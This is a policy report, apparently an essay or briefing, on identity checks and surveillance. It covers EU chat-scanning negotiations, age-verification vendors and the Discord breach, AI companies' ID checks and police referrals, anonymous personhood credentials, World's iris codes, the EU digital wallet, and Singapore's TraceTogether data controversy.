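Governments disagree about what scanning should cover. A leaked German diplomatic cable from 18 November lists at least nine countries that want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming, while some others want known images only, according to the anoni.net digest. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the IWF has told the Irish government, which chairs the Council's negotiations, that "children's safety online is at risk" without a quick agreement. Breyer (2026), a former MEP who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed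 an open letter urging the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning.

Encryption is also in dispute again. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. But Reuter reports that in a document leaked on 1 December, Ireland proposes removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow companies to scan messages on users' phones. Its president, Stefan von Raumer, argues that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful just because companies choose to do it, and their users have no say.

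National ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss their negotiating position, and the final round of talks is due on 8 December. Making scanning permanent could weaken the legal case for it because, according to the preamble to the temporary law, permanent and indiscriminate monitoring interferes with the confidentiality of communications. If the talks fail, the temporary exemption continues until April 2028, when companies will again have to stop scanning private messages unless lawmakers renew the exemption.

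## Identity checks by private companies and AI developers

Software for detecting grooming works better with data on which users are children, and laws in Britain, Australia and many American states already require many websites to check ages. AI developers have also begun asking some customers for passports. Most of these companies hire specialist vendors to do the checks. This avoids a central state register, but one vendor can end up holding face images and documents from the customers of many unrelated services.

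### How an outsourced check works

The website sends the user to the vendor's page or app for the same document and selfie check that banks use for remote customers. Persona, an American vendor, tells users sent from LinkedIn that it may also check their details with a "global network of third-party data partners". Depending on what the client orders, the software may look for the user on watchlists, such as sanctions lists, and examine their device and internet address for signs of fraud. The vendor then reports a result to the client, which decides what to do.

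After an identity check, both the website and the vendor that ran the check may hold data about it. The website keeps the result and perhaps a name or birth date, while the vendor keeps the images for a period set by law, its contract or its own policy. Keeping the images longer makes it easier to handle appeals and to recognise a fraudster who returns under another name, but it also gives thieves more time to steal them and police more time to obtain them.

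### Age laws and deletion

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks. Ofcom accepts several methods, including bank records, credit cards and software that estimates age from a face. The Act sets no deadline for deleting the data, but under general data protection law companies may keep it only as long as they need it and may not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. This is the negotiable standard that Kornweitz criticised. Some people evidently avoided the checks by using VPN apps, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Daily use of these apps roughly doubled after the rule took effect and then fell back.

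Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for platforms that don't. Platforms must destroy information collected for an age check after using it for that check, and they generally need the user's specific consent to use it for anything else. They also can't make government identification the only way to prove age. By January 2026, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, although that figure doesn't show how many children opened new ones.

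About half of US states require age checks on pornography sites. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's law by six votes to three in June 2025. That law forbids a site or its vendor from keeping identifying information, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation.

The Australian and Texan rules offer better protection than a general duty to be reasonable, because a regulator can establish a violation by finding an old passport photograph on a server. But outsiders can rarely inspect a vendor's servers, so they often don't learn that a company kept data until someone steals it.

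### The Discord breach

Discord, a chat platform, announced on 3 October 2025 that hackers had got into a customer support system. Five days later it said that about 70,000 users "may have had government-ID photos exposed", according to SecurityWeek. The hackers also took names, email addresses, billing information, IP addresses and messages to support staff. According to a blog post by Proton, which sells privacy software, the hackers claimed to have over 2.1 million identity photographs. Nobody has substantiated that number, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate.

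Discord had the photographs because automated age checks make mistakes. Users wrongly classified as too young could appeal by sending an identity document, which a support vendor reviewed. Only people who had contacted support staff were affected, which suggests that the images were in support records and not in the age-check system. A promise to delete selfies straight after a check does little to protect someone whose passport is attached to a support ticket. Appeals are still necessary, because an adult could otherwise lose access after a wrong age estimate, but the documents submitted need their own deletion deadline.

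Fortune (2026) reports that Discord called the incident a breach of its contractor 5CA and "not a breach of Discord". 5CA denied handling identity documents for Discord or being hacked, but it acknowledged possible human error. Because the companies' accounts conflicted, users could not tell who had failed to protect their documents.

In February 2026 Discord announced age checks for users worldwide, then postponed them after protests. It planned to classify most adults automatically by their device, their activity and the age of their account, according to *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026). Discord would collect fewer passports this way, but it would have to analyse everyone's behaviour.

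### What Persona's software can check

Discord had also tested Persona with some British users. In February 2026 security researchers found 2,456 files of Persona's code exposed on a server authorised for US government work, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*. The code listed 269 checks. The Rage reported that it could compare a selfie with watchlist photographs and search for "adverse media", meaning news that links a person to any of 14 subjects, such as terrorism or espionage. One check looked for "suspicious" faces, a term the code did not define.

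Persona replied that the domain had never had a federal customer and contained no customer data. According to The Blaze, Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said that OpenAI, another client, did not use the facial watchlist feature. PC Gamer cautioned that it was unclear how much of the code had applied to Discord's test.

The code shows 269 checks that clients can order, which is evidence of surveillance capacity but a poor measure of actual surveillance. Many of the checks are probably routine. One, for instance, searches Social Security death records, which is a sensible way to catch a thief using a dead person's identity. But PiunikaWeb (2026) notes that the government and consumer versions reportedly share the same underlying code, so a client using only an age check could probably add a watchlist search without building anything, and the user would see the same request for a selfie.

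The researchers also questioned how long Persona keeps face data. The code appeared to set a maximum of three years, whereas OpenAI had told its users the period was one year. Both figures could be correct if OpenAI chose a shorter period than the software allows, but users can't confirm that.

### Who must show a passport to use an AI model

Ordinary use of ChatGPT generally doesn't require identification. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to submit an official's or employee's government ID to use certain advanced models through its API, which lets other programs use its models. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes identity or business checks for "certain products, features, models, or programs", with each person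 able to verify only one account or organisation.

The most elaborate checks are for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes how OpenAI shifted its emphasis in April 2026 from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software is useful to both the bank's defenders and thieves, and it is hard to tell from a request which of them sent it. OpenAI's models therefore refuse many such requests by default, but fewer from approved customers.

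The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on some models. Applicants must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, which makes it much harder for someone else to take over an approved account. Daybreak Red covers more powerful models and is generally open only to organisations. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval, and OpenAI accepts requests to it only from approved internet addresses.

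For biology, OpenAI asks for a verifiable identity, an institutional affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. This is sensible because a passport shows who someone is but not whether they work in a properly run laboratory.

Anthropic's checks have a less definite scope. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to verify their identity when accessing "certain capabilities", during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. A customer can predict that applying for hacking tools will lead to a passport check, but can't predict when a routine integrity check will lead to one.

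| Check | What the user provides | Who holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT age check | Selfie, government ID or both, depending on the country | Persona; OpenAI receives a birth date or age estimate | Persona deletes the images within 7 days |
| OpenAI identity check for API customers | Government ID and, if requested, a selfie | OpenAI's help page doesn't specify | OpenAI's help page doesn't specify |
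| Claude identity check | Government ID and possibly a selfie | Persona; Anthropic can view records when needed, for example in an appeal | Anthropic sets the period but doesn't publish it on its help page |

The age check has the clearest limit, because most ChatGPT users never face it. Software instead estimates their age from signals such as the general topics they discuss and the times of day they use the service. In *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises to stop these predictions for anyone who verifies their age, so users who don't want their habits analysed this way can show Persona their face or a document instead. In some places, including Italy, the law requires users to verify their age.

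Both companies promise to limit reuse of verification data. Anthropic says it won't train models on the data or share it for marketing, but it will disclose it in response to valid legal demands. Neither company accepts a digital driving licence for identity checks. Excluding them probably makes the system simpler to run across many countries, but users must photograph a whole document, which might reveal more than a signed digital credential would.

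### Customers who rent computing power

Someone who trains their own model on rented servers doesn't need an account with OpenAI or Anthropic. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department therefore proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. To find out which customers were foreign, the companies would have had to ask all of them for some information. The proposal had not become a final rule when President Biden left office a year later.

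In 2023, the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a narrower scheme that would apply know-your-customer (KYC) checks only to customers renting enough computing power to build the most advanced AI models. These customers spend millions of dollars and are mostly companies, so the checks would barely affect private individuals. The scheme also wouldn't require anyone to read what the customers write.

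A buyer could evade the rule by splitting an order among several shell companies. The rule would also miss most fraudsters, because running an existing model to clone a voice takes far less computing power than training a new one. Lawmakers could lower the computing threshold to catch them, but the rule would then also cover students and small businesses. Even a fixed threshold would cover more customers each year if computing kept getting cheaper.

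### When AI companies call the police

OpenAI's automated systems search conversations for signs of planned violence and flag accounts. Trained staff then read the surrounding conversation and decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or investigate further. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

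These rules came under public scrutiny after an 18-year-old killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned the killer's account in June 2025 but had not told the police, because its staff saw no credible and imminent plan. The Logic reports that Canadian ministers summoned the company and threatened to change the law.

In a letter to the government, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote that the company had already loosened its criteria for referring cases in the previous several months. A user no longer had to mention a target, a means and a time before staff could refer the case, and under the new criteria they would have reported the killer's account. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI had discovered the killer's second account only after the killer's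 name became public.

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It has not published how many led to charges, how many were mistaken or how the total compares with earlier quarters, but it has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. In October it also announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence, and that accounts might be paused after several such chats (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026).

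Two cases suggest the value and the risk of these referrals. A Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and the local sheriff's office received two months of his messages. Police found that he had also been harassing her directly, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). In Brazil, police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He denies guilt and was released under restrictions after 54 days in custody.

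In the Florida case, the file contained only the man's side of the conversation, and the Brazilian's lawyer says the same of his client's file. ChatGPT's replies could matter to both prosecutors and defendants, because they might show that a user was writing fiction or that the chatbot had tried to talk him out of committing a crime.

Referrals are separate from government requests for user data. OpenAI (2026) says it answers these requests only when they come with valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. It received 71 requests in the second half of 2024, 309 in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency reports. Of the 794, 146 were for the content of conversations or other material, 620 were for other data such as account details, and 28 were emergency requests. In the second half of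 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of 10 emergency requests.

These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and much smaller than the number of child-safety reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Those reports are compulsory, whereas OpenAI largely sets its own threshold for reporting violent intentions. Anthropic's public figures on national security demands reveal less, giving a range of 0 to 99 received in 2024.

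OpenAI monitors conversations to enforce its usage rules and now also passes leads to the police. The company has announced this expansion publicly, but no legislature has debated how dangerous a private conversation must sound before staff report it. Staff may miss another killer if the threshold is too high, but if it is too low, police will question people who were venting, and others may stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot that might have directed them to help.

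### One dangerous capability or every conversation

Checks for a dangerous capability affect few people. In April, OpenAI planned to extend its cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Someone who doesn't want to show a passport can still use ChatGPT with its normal safeguards. Defenders who verify their identity get help that the company would hesitate to offer anonymous users, while an attacker has to obtain a false or borrowed identity, risk leaving evidence or use another model. OpenAI has not published how many attacks this prevents. Determined criminals can download openly available models, which need no account, so the checks are most valuable while the restricted models are clearly better.

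Requiring every user to give a legal name would make it easier to enforce bans and trace threats. It might have linked the Tumbler Ridge killer's two accounts. But OpenAI had already found the first account and decided not to report it, so its threshold for reporting was a bigger obstacle than anonymity. Police also found the Florida man even though ChatGPT doesn't generally ask users for identification. Email addresses, phone numbers, payment records and internet addresses often identify people well enough for an investigation with legal authority.

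Universal identity checks would do little about AI-enabled fraud, because scammers already use stolen documents and hire other people to pass checks for them, and could switch to models that don't require identification. A breach could connect named people to questions about their illnesses, marriages or legal troubles. South Korea's real-name rule reduced participation even though it covered only public comments. Checks on chatbot users may discourage more people, because they tell chatbots things they would never post. The extra protection seems too small to justify these harms.

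Even an identity check for one capability can link a person's unrelated conversations to their name. Approval belongs to an account, so if a security researcher verifies their identity and then uses the same account to ask about a medical problem, that conversation is tied to their verified name. By default, Daybreak approval doesn't include Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't store prompts. Researchers can reduce the exposure by keeping a separate account for personal use, but it would be safer for the company to store proof of identity apart from conversations and delete that proof on a published schedule.

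## Credentials that prove personhood or age without revealing identity

A website doesn't need its users' names to keep out bots, and to check ages it needs only proof that a visitor is an adult. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on anonymous credentials, which let people prove one fact about themselves without disclosing anything else. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed using them against AI-powered deception. Two large projects aim for similar privacy: World, a private network that scans people's irises, and the digital identity wallet that every EU country is supposed to offer. Cryptography can prevent such systems from recording where people use their credentials, but it can't stop a website from demanding more information than it needs.

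### The 2024 proposal

A personhood credential certifies that its holder is a real person. Adler and colleagues require that each issuer give a person only one credential. They also require that the holder use a different pseudonym with each service, and that nobody be able to trace a pseudonym to the holder's other accounts, even if the issuer and all the services pool their records.

The proposal depends on AI's inability, as of 2024, to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography. A government, charity or company could issue the credentials, checking for duplicates using identity documents, biometrics or a network of people who vouch for one another.

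Each person is limited to one credential per issuer because a single worldwide issuer could exclude anyone it chose. If a forum accepts credentials from three issuers, one person can open three accounts instead of one, but that is still far fewer than the thousands a bot operator might open with email addresses.

Several of the paper's main authors worked at OpenAI or Microsoft, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company that led World's development. The paper states that it endorses no particular system.

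### One person, two forums

Suppose Ana wants to join a gardening forum and a politics forum that each allow one account per person. She first enrols with an issuer, which checks that her passport is genuine and that nobody has enrolled with its number before. Her phone generates a secret key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to a list. The issuer marks the passport number as used, but it doesn't have to record which key belongs to that passport.

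When Ana joins the gardening forum, her phone sends a proof that she holds the secret key to one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one. The phone also combines her secret key with the forum's name to compute a string called a nullifier, say 7F3A. The same key and name always give the same string, but nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the key. The proof also shows that the nullifier was computed correctly, so Ana can't invent one. The forum stores 7F3A as her pseudonym. On the politics forum, the same secret key produces a different string, C912.

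The politics forum later bans Ana for abuse by blocking C912. If she returns with a new email address, her phone computes C912 again and the forum rejects her. She can still use the gardening forum, whose moderators can't tell that 7F3A and C912 are the same person. If both forums and the issuer pooled their records, they couldn't connect the two strings to each other or to a public key without Ana's secret key, even if the issuer had noted which public key was hers.

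If both forums used the same name in the calculation, Ana would have the same nullifier on both, and the forums could link her accounts. Her phone therefore has to verify which service it is dealing with. The list also has to be long, because a proof that someone is one of five people gives them little anonymity.

### A zero-knowledge proof in small numbers

Ana's phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a toy version, everyone agrees to calculate powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Ana's secret key is 7, so her public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ (128) is divided by 23. Anyone could find the 7 by trial and error here, but real systems use numbers so large that this would take far too long.

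To prove she knows the secret, Ana picks a random number, 4, and sends the forum 16, which is 2⁴. The forum replies with a random challenge, 3. Ana multiplies the challenge by her secret and adds her random number to get 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this system, so she can subtract 22 and send 3. The forum then checks that 2³ has the same remainder as 16 × 13³. Both come to 8, so it accepts the proof.

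Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare for one challenge, but would have only a 1 in 11 chance that the forum would choose it. The forum doesn't learn the secret because Ana's random number masks it. The forum could have made up the exchange by choosing the challenge and the answer first, then working out the opening number that fits them.

Ana can use the same trick to hide which public key is hers. She makes up an exchange for every other key on the list and answers honestly for her own. The forum requires all the challenges to add up to a number it chose, so she can fake every exchange but one. Ring signatures, one of the methods Adler and colleagues mention, have a similar effect, and other methods produce much shorter proofs.

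A proof of age works much the same way. The issuer signs Ana's date of birth, and her phone proves that it holds a valid signature on a date at least 18 years ago. A website that checks only age doesn't need a nullifier, because it doesn't matter whether the same adult has visited before. But without one, the website can't tell if one adult's phone is producing proofs for many children.

### What the credential can't stop

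Personhood credentials, according to the paper proposing them, don't verify legal identity, so they can't directly stop someone from posing as a particular person. A scammer who clones a chief executive's voice is a real person and can get a credential. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a company that makes video avatars suspends the credentials of users it catches impersonating others. This would make it harder for an impersonator to start again, but it wouldn't undo the first fraud.

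Personhood credentials are more useful against deception that needs many accounts. Adler and colleagues give the example of the 2017 US consultation on net neutrality, which received nearly 18 million fake comments. Limiting each person to a few comments would have made that much more expensive. But the paper illustrates the benefits with hypothetical companies, so it doesn't show how much fraud would fall. Many of the investment scams that dominate the FBI's figures on AI fraud might need only a few convincing accounts.

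People can also rent out their credentials. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent per puzzle to solve the tests that websites use to exclude bots, and the paper warns that similar "authentication farms" could emerge for personhood checks. In 2023, before World's public launch, traders reportedly offered its credentials for about $30. At that price, 10,000 fake accounts would cost $300,000, which is too much for most spammers but not for a government running a propaganda campaign.

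The paper suggests discouraging trading by making credentials expire or by having holders regularly prove they are still the rightful owners. But expiry can weaken bans, because if Ana's next credential has a new secret key, her phone will compute a new nullifier and the politics forum won't recognise her. The same could happen when she replaces a lost phone. If the issuer could recreate her old key from her passport number, the forum would still recognise her, but the issuer could also work out her pseudonym on every forum.

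Issuers would still have considerable power. They could refuse credentials to dissidents or secretly create extra ones for themselves. The extra credentials would be hard to detect because nobody can trace how people use credentials. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and a choice of issuers.

Websites could also push people to reveal more. If abuse continues among verified users, people may feel they have to give their names to seem trustworthy, and readers may dismiss those without a credential. A dishonest site might ask users to upload a passport to "renew" a credential that doesn't require one. Websites can still track people through their browsers and internet addresses, which the credential doesn't hide.

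Unlinkability also makes law enforcement harder. Chinese police can find the person behind a network number, but an issuer of personhood credentials couldn't tell investigators who C912 is, so they would have to rely on internet addresses, payments and other evidence.

### If AI can break the cryptography

In 2024, Adler and colleagues described personhood credentials as "not forgeable by AI systems". That assumption is now less certain. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that researchers used one of the company's models to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The discovery did not affect any system in use.

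On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They did not name the vulnerable algorithms.

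Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed on the findings. Prince advised people to assume that the findings concern anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, two families of cryptographic methods that protect most internet connections. Many anonymous credential systems and the ordinary signatures planned for the EU wallet also use elliptic curves.

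If Prince is right, someone who obtained the method might be able to forge an issuer's signature and create credentials for as many fake people as they wanted. The issuer could recover by changing its algorithm and replacing everyone's credentials, but lost privacy would be harder to restore. In Ana's case, an attacker who could derive secret keys from the public list could compute her nullifiers for every forum and look for them in old records. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and they could also collect pseudonyms to link to people later. An issuer could reduce this risk by publishing only a scrambled fingerprint of each key.

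*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve, and treats the ability to change algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness. Anonymous credentials may be harder to change than ordinary signatures. Researchers have designed versions that should resist quantum computers, but these generally need larger proofs and have had less testing. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, when many Europeans may be receiving their first wallets.

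### World's iris codes

World, which launched as Worldcoin in 2023, issues a credential called World ID. To get one, a person looks into the Orb, a spherical device that photographs their face and eyes. Software turns the texture of each iris into an iris code, a string of thousands of ones and zeros. Two photographs of the same eye give slightly different codes, while codes from different eyes typically differ in almost half of their digits. The software counts the digits that differ between a new code and each one already enrolled, and if any count is too low, World refuses to issue another credential.

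World's duplicate check, like Aadhaar's, requires data on everyone who has enrolled. World at first kept whole iris codes in a database. In 2024 it said that it had deleted them and would store the codes in pieces with several organisations. For example, a program could split the number 7 by giving one organisation a random number, such as 52, and another organisation 55. The two add up to 107, and dropping the hundreds gives 7. Neither organisation can learn anything from its number alone, because every secret from 0 to 99 is equally consistent with it. The organisations can compare a new code with the stored ones by calculating with their pieces, without any of them seeing a whole code.

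If iris codes are split among several organisations, a thief who broke into one would get nothing useful. But in a three-party version that World's engineers described in 2024, any two parties could together reconstruct the codes. The codes can also still be searched while split. If the organisations cooperated, police with a good enough image of someone's iris could find out whether that person had enrolled. They wouldn't learn from the code the person's name or where the person had used the credential.

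Regulators have mostly objected to World's enrolment process, which better proofs wouldn't change. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop operating there, partly because it could keep some biometric data for up to ten years. World gives people cryptocurrency when they join, and in January 2025 Brazil's regulator banned payment for iris scans because payment could interfere with free consent. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, and that November Thailand ordered it to delete data on about 1.2 million people. Adler and colleagues note that some earlier restrictions in other countries have ended.

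If World erases someone's code completely, it can't tell when that person enrols again. This became a problem in December 2024, when Bavaria's data protection authority ordered World to provide a data deletion process that complied with EU law. World appealed, arguing that its split codes are anonymous. It had earlier introduced a six-month wait before deletion, which slows repeat enrolment but would still let a banned user return with a new credential afterwards.

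World announced in July 2024 that it had reached 6 million sign-ups, according to Adler and colleagues. By the end of 2025 it had verified fewer than 20 million people, though Altman has talked of reaching a billion. A website that required World ID would so far exclude nearly everyone, which for now protects people from being forced to enrol.

### The EU wallet and its signatures

The EU wallet is a phone app for identity cards, driving licences, diplomas and other official documents. Governments already know who the holders are, so they don't need a new biometric database to find people who register twice. The holder can show a bank their legal name or, in principle, prove to a website only that they are over 18.

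The 2024 regulation behind the wallet bars issuers and anyone else from obtaining data, after a document is issued, that would allow a person's activity to be "tracked, linked or correlated", unless the person explicitly agrees. The wallet must also support methods that prevent separate uses from being linked where a service doesn't need to identify the person. In 2021 the Commission proposed giving each user a unique and permanent identifier, but lawmakers removed this general requirement after privacy objections.

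In 2024 more than a dozen cryptographers warned that the Commission's technical design did not meet the law's privacy requirements. The design relied on ordinary digital signatures. An issuer signs a set of scrambled entries, one for each fact about the holder, and the holder's phone unscrambles only the entry a website needs. Even if that entry shows only that the person is over 18, the website also receives the signature, which is the same every time the phone shows that copy of the document. Websites and the issuer can therefore match their records.

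Issuers can give each phone a batch of copies of a credential, each with a different signature and used only once. This stops websites from matching visitors by their signatures, but an issuer that kept a record of the signatures can still match them by combining it with the websites' records. The European Commission's template for an age-check app, published in July 2025, uses batches of single-use proofs. The app spares people from sending websites photographs of their passports, as document-based age checks often require, but single-use proofs alone don't meet the standard that Adler and colleagues set.

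The cryptographers recommended anonymous credentials, in which the phone proves that it has a valid signature without showing it. The secure chips in phones make credentials hard to copy, but they generally support only ordinary signatures, not the special ones that many anonymous credentials need. In 2025 Google released software that avoids this problem with a zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary signature. *TechDispatch #3/2025*, from the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommends anonymous credentials where a service doesn't strictly need to identify people, but notes that few systems have adopted them.

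### Registration, over-asking and a missed deadline

The regulation is meant to limit what data websites and companies request. Each must register in its own country, declare what data it intends to request and request nothing else. It must also let people use pseudonyms unless the law requires identification. A bank could therefore register to collect names, while an online wine shop should need only proof of age. But EU rules let each country decide whether to issue certificates that list the data a company has registered to request. Without a certificate, a phone can't as easily warn its owner that the wine shop is requesting more data than it registered for.

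Experts warned at a German parliamentary hearing in October 2026 that the country's digital wallet could lead to over-identification, according to *Klappt das mit der digitalen Brieftasche?* (2026) by the digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. They fear companies will ask for verified names where people used to be anonymous, simply because asking has become easy. Lohninger and Zimmermann (2026) told the parliament in *Digitale Identitätengesetz (DIdG)* that the government's bill lacked essential safeguards and risked becoming a gift to large technology companies. They want stricter approval for riskier uses and no obligation to use biometrics. Their organisation, epicenter.works, has inside knowledge of the wallet project from serving on its juries.

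Every EU country must offer a wallet by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had delivered one. In early December a Latvian official said practically no country would meet the deadline and he expected the wallet in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The Commission was still working on the certification requirements. Germany plans to release its app in January.

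The delay could help privacy. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups warn the safeguards aren't ready and the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. Unlinkable proofs are much easier to add before millions of people and thousands of companies rely on an older design. But if governments use the extra months only to finish the apps, the apps will launch with the signatures the cryptographers criticised.

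### Which expansions cryptography blocks

Unlinkable credentials do the most to prevent an identity system from being used for new purposes or by new organizations, because they leave no central log for a tax office to search or police to demand. A government could order the issuer to make the software report each use, but security researchers might notice the change on people's phones.

This protection applies only when someone uses the credential. World's iris codes, government identity registers and websites' own records still exist, and officials can find new uses for them. With the ordinary signatures planned for the EU wallet, an issuer and a website could also match their records if they broke the law.

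Cryptography does little to stop companies from demanding new kinds of data. A zero-knowledge proof lets a user show only that she is an adult, but a website can still refuse to admit her unless she also gives her name and address. Requiring companies to register the data they plan to request can limit such demands if regulators reject excessive requests and penalise companies that make them. Asking for users' consent is much less effective, as South Korea's face checks for new phones showed.

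Cryptography also doesn't stop a credential from becoming compulsory. The EU regulation makes the wallet voluntary and forbids services from disadvantaging people who don't use it. As in India, this will mean little if the other ways to prove identity are slow or disappear. Better privacy could even make it easier to defend requiring a credential, since fear of surveillance was one reason so many Britons opposed Starmer's digital ID. A government that required an unlinkable credential for posting online could truthfully say that the credential didn't let it track anyone, but it could still silence a critic by refusing to renew theirs.

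## Promises of single use under police pressure: Singapore's contact tracing and German truck tolls

Cryptography can keep an identity system from recording where people use it, but some systems exist to record people's movements or contacts. Singapore's COVID-19 app, TraceTogether, logged whom its users had been near, and Germany's truck toll system logs which roads trucks take. Both governments said they would use the data for a single purpose, but police in both countries wanted it to investigate killings. Singapore's ministers had only given assurances, which conflicted with an existing police power. The German parliament passed a ban on other uses that overrides such powers, and the ban has lasted more than 20 years.

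### What TraceTogether recorded

Singapore launched its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. The health ministry's server sent each phone temporary identifiers, which it made by encrypting the user's ID. The phone broadcast one identifier over Bluetooth and regularly switched to another. Nearby phones with the app stored the identifiers they received, along with the time and signal strength, and deleted them after 25 days. A stranger who picked up an identifier couldn't tell whose it was, and the app did not record location. People without a suitable phone could carry a small token that did the same job.

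The log stayed on the phone until its owner tested positive and uploaded it at a contact tracer's request. The ministry then used its key to link the identifiers to people. Apple and Google offered governments another design, in which the phone itself checked whether it had been near an infected person's phone, so health officials learned no names. Singapore wanted names so that its tracers could call people.

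With a companion system, SafeEntry, people scanned a code when they entered shops and workplaces, and a record of each visit went straight to a government server. Ministers said the two systems together had cut the average time to trace contacts from four days to less than a day and a half.

### An assurance that the law contradicted

In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Singapore's digital programmes, wrote on Facebook that only authorised contact tracers would use the contact tracing data, to find infected people, according to the news site Mothership (2021). The government needed people to believe this. Pritam Singh (2021), the leader of the opposition, recalled that sign-ups were still around 50 percent of the population in early December. They reached 70 percent on 21 December, after the government issued tokens and made 70 percent a condition for relaxing pandemic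 restrictions.

Two weeks later, an MP asked whether police could use the data. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) replied that the Criminal Procedure Code let police obtain any data for criminal investigations, including TraceTogether's. Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* explains that under the Code, an officer can demand data by written order if they consider it "necessary or desirable" for an investigation. TraceTogether's operators changed its privacy statement the same day as the ministry's reply.

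On 5 January 2021 Balakrishnan told Parliament, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC [Criminal Procedure Code] when I spoke." The government also disclosed that police had already sought TraceTogether data in a murder investigation. They got nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app.

Balakrishnan later said he learned of the problem in October 2020, when a member of the public asked him about it. The government still ran its sign-up drive that winter without correcting the assurance. The Workers' Party (2021), Singh's party, complained that ministers could have avoided the furore by being clear from the start.

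This case is an awkward fit for Koops's definition of function creep, because nobody had added a new use in small steps. An Act of Parliament had let police demand the data since the app's first day. The minister who promised otherwise could guide the officials who ran TraceTogether, but he had no authority to override the Act.

### Seven categories of crime

The disclosure caused a public outcry, and critics called it a breach of trust, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. On 8 January, in MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government acknowledged its error and promised legislation. The government introduced an urgent bill on 1 February, and Parliament passed it the next day.

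The law limits personal data from TraceTogether, SafeEntry and a similar system for workers in dormitories to contact tracing, except in investigations of seven categories of serious crime, including murder, rape, kidnapping, terrorism and drug trafficking. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) told Parliament that if prosecutors reduce a serious charge to a minor one, they can't use the data to prove the minor charge. The maximum fine for an official who misuses the data rose from S$5,000 to S$20,000, while the maximum prison term stayed at two years. The government would have to return to Parliament to add another category of crime.

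Balakrishnan said it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work, according to TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021). If a child has been kidnapped, a list of the phones that were near hers could greatly help police in the first few hours. The main counterargument, made by opposition MP Gerald Giam in *TraceTogether and police investigations* (2021), is that police access could discourage people from using the app and so hinder the fight against the pandemic.

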